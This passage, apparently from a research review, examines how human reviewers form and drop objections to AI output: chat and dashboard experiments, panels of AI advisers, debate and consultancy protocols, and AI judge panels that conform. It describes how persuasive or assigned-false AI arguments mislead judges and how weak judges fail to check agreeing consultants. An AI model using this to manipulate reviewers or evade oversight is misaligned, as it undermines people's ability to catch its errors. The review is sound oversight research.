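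Markou and Chan report that the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but only 81.8% of those backed by only a majority. The divided cases were probably harder, so the dissent may not have caused the difference, but a decision-maker can take dissent into account only if the record includes it. In 2026, one committee made its recommendation by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. A form that stored only "recommended" would have left out the six votes against and the abstention.

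Recording everything reviewers say could make them less candid. Members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee seem to have changed how they spoke even though the transcripts wouldn't be published for five years, whereas a manager can read a chat log the same day. One compromise is to keep each reviewer's verdict and reasons but let the team discuss tentative doubts off the record. The drawback is that someone investigating why a dangerous output got through won't be able to see who raised a doubt and then dropped it.

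## Experiments on reviewing AI output by chat

Someone who reviews an AI system's work in a chat window may have only the system to disagree with, whereas a dissenting committee member has to disagree with other people. In other cases, several AI systems give advice, or a group of people discusses a decision in a chat where an AI system also posts.

Most experiments on these arrangements measure how often people accept the AI's advice. When a reviewer stops objecting, the AI may have persuaded her, she may still disagree but say nothing, or she may defer, meaning that her own check still points to an error but she thinks the AI is more likely to be right. These three cases look the same in most data.

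### Politeness toward computers

In 1999, Nass, Moon and Carney reported that people rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating. People often do the same with each other, judging a colleague's talk less harshly when the colleague asks for their opinion.

This result is closer to evidence of withheld objections than most later findings, because it concerns the effect of who asked the question rather than how well the computer had done its job. If people gave their real opinion when they answered elsewhere, they withheld some criticism from the computer they were judging. But giving a kind rating has few consequences, and the same people might still have refused to act on a wrong answer.

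If reviewers are polite to chatbots, they will object less often, or more mildly, when asked "Was this helpful?" in the chat window than when asked on a separate form. *More Isn't Always Better* reviews later research on the idea that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. In some of this research, people gave a robot's answer more weight as evidence when the task was uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions. Recent experiments on chat interfaces mostly test whether people follow the AI's advice, so they don't show whether reviewers soften their criticism when a current chatbot asks for it.

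### Chat compared with a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether chat helps people judge an AI system's advice. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, a set of methods for showing how a model reached its answer. Each of the 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

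The five groups of participants got different help in understanding the recommendation. One group got none. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts counted most, or the smallest change to the application that would reverse the recommendation. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing questions from buttons and menus. One of these chatbots also compared the AI's reasons with those participants had given for their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which selected suitable explanations and described them in its own words.

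| Average per participant | No explanations | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat comparing reasons | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Switched from a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all disagreements | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
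| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The first row matters most for oversight. Without explanations, participants who had correctly disagreed with the AI kept their answer more often than not, but with the free chat they nearly always gave it up.

It is less clear that chat caused this. Participants who used the dashboard, which involves no conversation, also gave up nearly half of their correct disagreements with the AI. Of the three chats, only the free one differed significantly from the dashboard, and it did not differ significantly from the two scripted ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate fluent language as the cause. He and colleagues also added the free chat as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. The AI was right on 70% of the applications, so each participant saw only three wrong recommendations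 and had at most three chances to defend a correct answer.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer equally often with the dashboard and the free chat (third row). The free chat therefore didn't make people more compliant overall. It seems to have made them worse at choosing when to switch, although the differences in final accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

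This experiment recorded participants' private judgement by having them answer alone first, which many experiments on AI advice fail to do. It shows that participants had objections and then dropped them. They probably weren't just keeping quiet about their objections, since they could keep their first answer with a click and had no colleague they might annoy. It is harder to tell whether they were persuaded or deferred to the AI. He et al. favour an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have seen an explanation overestimate how well they understand the system, which would be a kind of persuasion.

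Two of their results fit deference better than persuasion. Participants named the three facts that had most influenced each of their decisions, and the free-chat group's choices matched the AI's most influential facts less closely than those of any other group with explanations. If the AI's reasons had persuaded them, the match should have been closer. The free-chat group also reported slightly less trust in the AI than the other groups with explanations, though this difference was not significant. According to the abstract, conversation improved understanding, but in the tests it showed no significant advantage over the dashboard.

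A smaller experiment found no difference between chat and a static page. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with experience of business decisions to predict hourly bike rentals. They trained the AI model on too little data so that it made recognisable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high wind. Everyone saw the model's predictions and charts of how each factor affected them. One group could ask a chatbot for help with the charts, and the other could read a list of questions and answers.

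Participants practised on sixteen cases and saw the true number of rentals after each one. Then they made new predictions without either kind of help. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. The chat group's error was 101 and the other group's was 98, a difference that could be due to chance. In a test of where the model went most wrong, the chat group was right 34% of the time and the other group 31%, compared with 17% for guessing.

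That test comes close to measuring whether people form an objection, because someone who can't tell where a model fails has little to object to. Chat neither helped nor hurt on this measure, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and many hardly used the help they had. Kruschel and colleagues do not report how often participants accepted a bad prediction, so their result doesn't contradict the low figure for free chat in the loan experiment. Their participants also knew from the start that the model had flaws, and saw some of them in the practice rounds. The chatbot explained charts, so people could use its help without giving up an answer of their own.

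Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, had 20 people use both a dashboard and a chatbot based on a large language model (LLM) for four simulated industrial decisions. Eighteen had a background in computer science. The chatbot made information easier to get, while the dashboard remained valuable for overview and checking. The researchers measured workload, time and accuracy, none of which shows on its own whether people accepted wrong advice.

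The difference they describe could still affect which objections people form. A chatbot answers the reviewer's questions one at a time, while a dashboard keeps many figures in view, including some she would not have thought to ask about. Chat is a quick way to check a suspicion that a program ignores refunds, but if the possibility hasn't occurred to her, she is more likely to notice the problem from a table with an empty refunds column. Figliè and colleagues cite an older comparison consistent with this, in which people got more accurate results from text queries on simple tasks and from a visual interface on complex ones.

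### Advice from several AI systems

Reviewers can also ask several AI systems about the same output. If the systems agree, a lone reviewer faces something like the unanimous majority in Asch's experiment, but with no people watching.

*More Isn't Always Better* reports experiments conducted in Japanese with 348 crowdworkers. Each participant predicted one of three things: whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. In each of 50 cases, they answered alone, read advice from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Every model was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while the participants' first answers were right on about 64%. Participants read a short explanation from each model in turn but could not reply, so the setting resembled a group chat in which only the AI systems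 post.

Three AI advisers improved accuracy over one on the income and dating tasks, but five did not improve it further. Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. When all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had been right kept their own answer in 21% to 42% of cases, depending on the task. When one of the three dissented, participants kept it in 60% to 75% of cases.

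The pattern with five advisers was less tidy. The table covers cases in which the participant first disagreed with most of the models.

| | All five agree | One dissents | Two dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority: income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Switched to the majority: reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Switched to the majority: dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| Final answer correct: income | 56% | 75% | 56% |
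| Final answer correct: reoffending | 67% | 37% | 45% |
| Final answer correct: dating | 62% | 49% | 38% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. The dissenter did not reliably make participants more accurate. On the reoffending task, they did much worse with one dissenter than with none, because they kept wrong first answers as well as right ones. Their accuracy appeared to improve on the income task, but this could be chance.

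A reviewer who follows five agreeing models may be reasoning well. If the models' errors were independent, each agreeing model would multiply the odds by 7/3 and each dissenter would cancel one supporter. The odds that the majority is right would then be:

- (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, when all five agree
- (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, when one dissents
- 7/3, or about 2.3 to 1, when two dissent

Someone who is right 64% of the time has odds of 16 to 9 in favour of her own first answer. When she weighs these against the models' advice, the odds still favour the majority by about 39 to 1 if no model dissents, 7 to 1 if one does and 1.3 to 1 if two do. On these assumptions, she should switch to the majority's answer every time.

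The models had learned from the same data, so their errors overlapped and their agreement was weaker evidence than this calculation implies. Still, the calculation suggests that the first dissenter should not have mattered much to someone who considered only the evidence. The sharp fall in how often people switched answers on the reoffending task could mean that the dissenter relieved some pressure to conform, as a single ally did in research on human groups. Or people may have taken any disagreement as a sign that the whole panel was unreliable.

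The experiment can't settle this because the researchers did not control when the models agreed. Agreement depended on the case and was probably more common when the facts clearly supported one conclusion. Participants may have switched more often in those cases partly because they found the facts convincing on a second look.

Some of their comments suggest deference, and others something closer to pressure. One person wrote that the majority "seemed more correct", and another that they "had to go along" with it. But the average rating for feeling pressure from the AI was below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group of the main experiment. People who reported more pressure also switched more in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell when the panel split. If people had privately rejected a unanimous answer but given in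 anyway, they should have become less sure of what they submitted. The confidence averages include people who had agreed with the panel from the start, so this is only a hint, but deference looks like a better explanation than suppressed dissent.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave three AI advisers human faces, names and a conversational style. Participants' accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen the plain version. If politeness were a major reason people follow AI advice, the more human presentation should probably have increased reliance.

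### A junior among three seniors

People who discuss an AI system's output with colleagues can face social pressure, and an AI system in the chat might help them resist it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways of doing this. They put 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. Each group had 20 minutes in a text chat to choose a new team leader and another 20 to choose a contractor.

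The researchers built disagreement into the roles. They told seniors to protect the company's stability, which favoured a safe option, and told juniors to prove themselves with a bold one. The chat showed each person's role beside every message. Seniors would also decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus, so the junior had a reason to keep quiet. (Everyone in fact received the same pay.)

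Each group made one of its two decisions without AI. For the other, twelve groups had an AI system that posted a gentle challenge to the majority after every eight messages, usually as a question. The other twelve had the same system, but the junior could also send it a private objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The AI kept posting its own challenges so that seniors couldn't tell which messages came from the junior. Only the junior knew about the relay.

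Chiang and colleagues had already proposed an LLM-powered devil's advocate in 2024, for groups that make decisions with AI assistance. They had compared such groups with individuals in 2023. The relay was meant to solve a problem with ordinary anonymous comments, which hide the dissenter's name but still reveal that somebody in the group disagrees.

Juniors answered questions about each discussion on scales from 1 to 7. "Psychological safety" here means feeling free to disagree without suffering for it.

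| Juniors' average | No AI | AI challenges | AI challenges and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised when the AI challenged the majority on its own account. One said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But juniors felt less safe and less satisfied with the relay than with no AI, even though it hid their objections completely. Each of the two AI columns covers only twelve juniors, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

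The interviews suggest why the relay went wrong. Some seniors paid little attention to the AI's messages, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This was a problem for a junior only when the AI was relaying her own objection, because she watched her colleagues dismiss it and could not defend it without revealing that it was hers. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then. One complained that the AI had put an idea too formally, and another wondered who would be responsible if a relayed argument changed the decision.

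Lee and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that the relay increased participation. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed more characters, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. More typing also doesn't necessarily mean more dissent, and the character count may include the private messages to the AI.

Neither version changed the outcome much. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time in all conditions. The AI's challenges made the juniors more content with decisions that still went against them. This also has a drawback for oversight, because a reviewer who feels heard by the group may be less inclined to take a serious objection elsewhere.

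The seniors do not seem to have persuaded the juniors. After both discussions, juniors still rated the bold option 5.96 out of 7 on average for the first task and 5.00 for the second. The question asked what they preferred in their assigned role, so some may have answered as they thought a junior should. If the ratings reflect their own views, many juniors still disagreed privately when the discussion ended.

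Some of the juniors who privately disagreed may have argued until the end and lost, while others may have stopped objecting to protect their bonus. The researchers counted messages and characters but did not compare each junior's private objections with what she wrote in the chat. The experiment therefore has most of the conditions under which people might withhold objections, including private disagreement and a cost to voicing it, but it doesn't show how many objections the juniors withheld.

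The result with the relay matches earlier research on computer discussion, where anonymity made minority arguments easier to express but less influential. Here the objection also lost weight because it seemed to come from a machine. Several participants said they might have paid more attention if it had seemed to come from a person. Lee and Lee distinguish anonymity from authenticity, meaning that a dissenter may want to hide her name and still have people recognise her view as a human one. But labelling a message as an anonymous colleague's would expose a lone junior, because the seniors would know they hadn't written it.

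The seniors dismissed the AI, whereas loan reviewers gave up correct answers in deference to one. One likely reason is that the questions differed. A loan recommendation depends on whether an applicant will repay, and people may believe that an AI system can judge this better than they can. Choosing between a safe candidate and a bold one is largely a matter of preference, so there is less reason to defer to an AI system. The seniors also had each other's support. The hidden-profile experiment, which used a partly informed chatbot, showed that groups don't always defer even on factual questions.

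Lee and colleagues suggest asking groups to respond to each of the AI's challenges before they make a decision. They also suggest letting a junior member edit the AI's wording of her objection, then choose when the AI posts it. They did not test either change. The first seems more useful for reviewing AI output because it would make an objection harder for a majority to ignore, although it would not oblige anyone to take the objection seriously.

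### How an AI teammate changes talk among people

An AI system that takes part in a discussion might also change how people respond to one another, even if nobody follows its advice. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon et al., 2026) compared 16 teams of two students and one AI system with 17 teams of three students. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) reports that the teams spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat, and that the AI system, a small version of Google's Gemini, had the fixed personality of a fellow student called "Clever Lamarr".

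The AI talked more than anyone else but added the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

This could matter to a reviewer who raises an objection in a team chat, because a constant stream of AI messages could bury the objection, and one that gets no reply is easy to forget. But Nixon and colleagues measured how the students talked and felt, not how many objections they had or voiced.

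Graffius points out that the number of people also differed, since all-human teams had three students and mixed teams had two plus the AI. Nixon and colleagues tried to allow for this by using measures for each student, but two people may talk differently from three even without an AI. A cleaner comparison would add the AI to a team of three students, or compare the mixed teams with pairs of students without an AI. The researchers also did not vary how much the AI talked, so its dominance may not be what made students feel less valued.

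Other experiments have found similar changes. In *Coordinating Minds*, researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to chat-based teams with or without an AI collaborator. Members of the all-human teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than members of the mixed teams. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the mixed teams overlooked any particular idea.

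*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) directly measured communication among team members who controlled different parts of a vehicle. People in all-human teams talked more often and for longer than people in teams with an AI. As the task became harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the teams with an AI talked less. If review teams behave like the teams with an AI, they would talk least about the difficult outputs, where one person is most likely to have noticed something the others missed. But the comparison is loose, because controlling a vehicle requires quick coordination and reviewing a document does not.

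An AI system could also affect how people describe a problem. Riedl et al. (2024) explain that groups who use the same names for things start to see the task, and one another, in the same way. This usually helps people work together, but in a review it could make some objections harder to form. If an AI system keeps calling an invented source a "formatting issue", reviewers who adopt the phrase may treat the problem as minor.

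People can also discuss an AI system among themselves. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight focus groups and twelve individuals about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Participants read explanations of the system, solved tasks about it, and decided whether the agency should deploy it. Groups built a shared understanding and found arguments on both sides. Individuals studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having someone to talk to.

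That is another reason for reviewers to reach a verdict alone before they discuss an output. However, the evidence comes from interviews with 43 people in all, and the groups and individuals may have differed in other ways. The participants also did not have to approve or reject particular outputs while the system defended them.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes an experimental design in which two people and an AI system discuss a moral problem. Each person answers alone both before and after the discussion. The AI either promotes consensus or argues against it, and a control group contains only people. The researchers tell participants that they will work with two other students and don't mention AI, so that nobody discounts a message because a machine wrote it.

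The last private answer can help separate persuasion from going along with the group. Suppose Ann first rejects a proposal, accepts it in the group, and rejects it again on her own. She probably never changed her mind. If she still accepts it on her own, the discussion may have persuaded her, or she may be deferring to the others' judgement. To find out whether she told the group about her doubts, researchers would also have to look for her objection in the chat log.

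## Debate protocols with human judges

Someone who reviews an AI system's work in a chat window has to think of objections herself. Debate is meant to supply them by having a second AI system argue against the first.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Details vary, but most debates follow these steps:

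1. The organiser takes a question with two possible answers and gives one answer to each of two AI systems, often copies of the same model.
2. Each system writes an opening argument for its answer.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge who knows less about the subject than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the system whose answer won.

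The proposal rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater argues that a lease lets the tenant leave early by quoting only half of a clause. The other debater has an incentive to quote the rest, and the judge can settle the matter by reading that clause instead of the whole lease.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. They typically assign the consultant to argue for the right answer half the time.

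Debate makes objections easier both to form and to voice. The opponent states the case against a wrong answer, so the judge only has to recognise that the case is sound. If she thinks one answer is wrong and the other is right, she has little reason to withhold her objection, because choosing one answer rejects the other and neither debater is a colleague she might offend.

### Early tests

The first experiments had mixed results, as Carro and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text, and their human judges benefited substantially from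 debate.

Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that when a consultant was more capable, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate.

Hiding the text makes the judge depend on the debaters, but part of debate's benefit may then come from quotations that the judge could not otherwise see. Debate might not have this advantage in ordinary review work, where someone checking an AI system's summary of a lease can usually open the lease. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and found that when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

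### Keeping a correct answer

Carro and colleagues tested human judges without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

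Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, each arguing for one of the two statements in at most 100 words per turn. The judges were people recruited online, and each judged only one topic. Before and after reading the debate, they chose a statement and rated their confidence. The whole project collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. The table compares the debate and consultancy conditions.

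| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 judges | 18 judges |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 judges | 16 judges |
| Average confidence before | 58 out of 100 | 57 out of 100 |
| Average confidence after | 68 out of 100 | 73 out of 100 |

The judges' accuracy improved significantly after debate (p = 0.028), while its small fall after consultancy was not statistically significant. Yet consultancy raised the judges' confidence more than debate did.

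Consultancy corrected mistaken judges about as often as debate. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 41% switched to the right one after consultancy and 35% after debate. Judges who began with the right answer were much more likely to give it up after consultancy (44%) than after debate (11%). A judge facing a consultant that argues for the wrong answer has to defend her own view alone. In a debate, one of the AI systems defends it for her, which may help her in the way that a single ally helps people resist a majority.

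Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The two groups' final accuracy differed by nine percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few people, and the debate group also started lower. An accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because it would have turned about half of the debate group's 38 correct answers into wrong ones, and only four changed.

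The two conditions also differed in interaction, as well as in the number of sides. Debate judges only read, while consultancy judges held a conversation with the consultant. The consultant had instructions to win and not to concede. An ordinary chatbot may correct itself when a user objects, so this kind of consultancy is probably a harsher test than most chat reviews.

Judges can also pick a side for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and manipulative presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it.

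### What the judge already believed

Before the specific question, Carro and colleagues asked each participant a more general one, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. In the debate condition, participants who got the general question right improved from 62% to 70% on the specific question, and those who got it wrong improved from 20% to 44%. The second group had more room to improve and still did worse than chance. Neither change was significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't establish that debate helps mistaken people more.

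In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also recorded what people believed before a debate. The claims were about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are more likely to have firm views. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, and the judge could question either one in each round. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges improved less in this experiment than in their own, although the judges in this one started with higher accuracy. The topics, the debaters and the judge's role all differed, so firm prior beliefs are only one possible reason.

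In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether judges learned something more general from a debate. After reading about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who now believed that airlines had flown supersonic aircraft could work out the answer, but one who had merely deferred to the winning debater would have no answer to copy. Of 89 judges, 50.6% were right about the debated question beforehand, and 58.4% were right about the new question afterwards. The final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition but not significantly better than chance, so the result is only weak evidence that the debates persuaded judges.

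### Why consultancy is an easy comparison to beat

Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability d, whether that answer is right or wrong. Since the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, her expected accuracy is

½ × d + ½ × (1 − d) = ½

A judge would score 50% whether she always believed the consultant or never did. The 48.8% score in the consultancy condition is therefore a poor measure of how much the judges deferred. The number of judges who changed their answers, 34 out of 80, is more informative.

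Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that beating this kind of consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. They also object to using the judge's accuracy as the measure of success. If an AI system chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything will be 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

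They propose measuring how much a system gains by telling the truth:

agent score difference = ln(probability the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it) − ln(probability she gives the false answer when the system argues for that)

If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge gives 0.8 to whatever she hears, the difference is zero, and the system has no incentive to be honest. A channel that leads reviewers to drop sound objections would lower the score, because false answers would become more believable.

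In a small test with school mathematics problems, debate scored best on this measure, and consultancy scored worse than giving the judge no argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, but their judge was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and people may be harder to mislead.

### Voting and discussion among judges

Several judges might catch a sound argument that one judge would miss. Carro and colleagues report results for judges who vote independently and for judges who talk to each other.

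After collecting the data, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate and took each group's majority answer, rather than running a separate voting experiment. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

The increase of 19 percentage points is an effect of debate, not of voting, because both figures come from votes. To see what voting adds, we have to compare the groups with individuals. In the three conditions that supplied the groups, about 58.6% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three judges each have probability p of being right, independently of one another, the probability that most of them are right is

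p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.586, this comes to 62.8%, almost exactly what the groups achieved. The comparison is rough because only two-thirds of those judges ended up in a group. It suggests that voting added about four percentage points, a difference too small to measure reliably with 72 groups.

In the discussion condition, 127 people judged a debate alone and then joined a chat room with other judges. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Each person then answered again on a private form and did not have to agree with the others.

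The judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% when they read the debate, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Seven people changed from right to wrong while they talked, and six from wrong to right. The discussion raised the judges' average confidence from 66 to 71 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

This is weak evidence about conformity. Nine in ten judges kept the answer they had before the discussion, so few privately adopted someone else's view. Carro and colleagues don't say whether the 13 who changed their answers had been outnumbered. They also don't compare the judges' private answers with the chat logs, so any withheld objections would have gone unnoticed.

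Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains, but the voting groups gained more because they started lower. Voting and discussion ended at almost the same accuracy (62.5% and 62.2%), though one figure counts groups and the other counts people. A better reason to prefer voting is that discussion took extra time without improving accuracy. As with the drug committees, organisers can also collect votes before the discussion, so that any dissent is recorded before people talk.

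### Panels of AI judges

The same project includes clearer evidence of conformity, but the judges were language models. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave each a true or false general belief through its instructions. The copies read a debate, answered, and then exchanged arguments over three rounds.

| | Minority judges who changed sides | Majority judges who changed sides |
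|---|---|---|
| Panel free to disagree | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Panel required to reach consensus | 53.8% | 5.1% |

Being outnumbered made a model more likely to change its answer, and requiring agreement roughly doubled how often minority judges did so. Models moved away from correct answers as well as toward them. In panels that were free to disagree, minority judges with a true general belief gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while those with a false belief adopted the correct answer in 17.7%, a difference that was not significant.

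When the panels had to agree, the share that reached the right answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The scoring may explain some of that drop, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that never agreed (4.1%) as wrong.

Deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and gave them different demographic profiles, but slightly lowered it in panels of identical models. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the profiles.

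None of the human groups had to agree, so it is unknown whether a consensus rule would affect people in the same way. A prompt also assigned the models their beliefs and told them to revise those beliefs if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A person with a reputation or a job at stake might yield for other reasons, or might refuse to yield.

### When the judge can also question the AI

Debaters argue for answers that researchers assign to them. In practice, a reviewer often knows which answer the AI system prefers and that the system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments.

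In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two answers to choose from. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then chatted with an older OpenAI model and revised their probabilities. They knew that the model was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the chat, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

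Both groups moved toward the model's preferred answer, but people who had read both arguments moved less. Their average shift on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), was 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others. Those shifts would take someone who began at 50% to about 74% and 83%, respectively.

Reading both arguments also made people more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001), though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. Across all questions, final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant improvement. The model alone scored 75%. People who read both arguments were also worse calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329. The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from the actual outcomes, so lower is better.

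The poorer calibration is understandable. If a model is right three times out of four, a reviewer who confidently accepts its answers is usually right. An opposing argument gives her a reason to doubt every answer, including the correct ones. A review team that measured only overall accuracy or calibration could therefore drop the opposing argument, even though it helps reviewers catch errors.

People could also find objections without a formal opponent. Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those, they noticed contradictions in the model's answers or worked out the right answer by asking questions in different ways. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the chat and gave arguments for it. False answers that were consistent with each other would be harder to catch.

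Study 2 gave reviewers more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions of the same kinds. Participants gave a first opinion, read the answer and then spent about 20 minutes on each question searching the web. Half the participants also received questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. These suggested questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

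Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people who confirm some of them may trust its conclusion more. Offering $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. That group was too small to show that reviewers are better off without AI.

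Here the AI's answer seems to have weakened objections before anyone decided whether to voice them. Recchia and colleagues warn that this can also happen when a judge only thinks she knows which answer a model prefers. A debate would then be less neutral than it appears, and hiding the model's preferred answer might not make it neutral.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. This suggested that ordinary conversation could be an effective form of oversight. But on the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6, and 3.6 versus 5.8 in a repeat of the experiment). Questions about a text showed no similar pattern. Recchia and colleagues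 suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That would let a person and a model do better together than either does alone, without anyone catching an error. Harder questions could also explain the pattern, by making conversations longer and answers worse.

### When the AI systems settle it themselves

Debaters have to defend their assigned answers to the end. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that lets two AI consultants change their answers. The consultants look for the point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each one either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A judge then reads the transcript and decides.

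The judges were again language models, weaker than the consultants. On difficult exam questions where the consultants initially disagreed and one of them was right, the judges averaged 62.1% with this procedure and 49.2% with debate. The judges averaged 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two consultants, who had no exchange with each other.

The consultants ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so it provided almost no check on them. The better consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge that knew which one it was would have done slightly better by trusting it from the start. In more than a third of cases, one consultant began with the right answer but both settled on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap".

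The correct objection was still in the transcript, but the judge almost never acted on it. A human judge might pay more attention to an argument that one consultant had abandoned, or might take the agreement as proof that the argument had failed. If she saw the two original answers before the discussion, she could at least form a view without knowing which one prevailed.

### What a forced verdict leaves out

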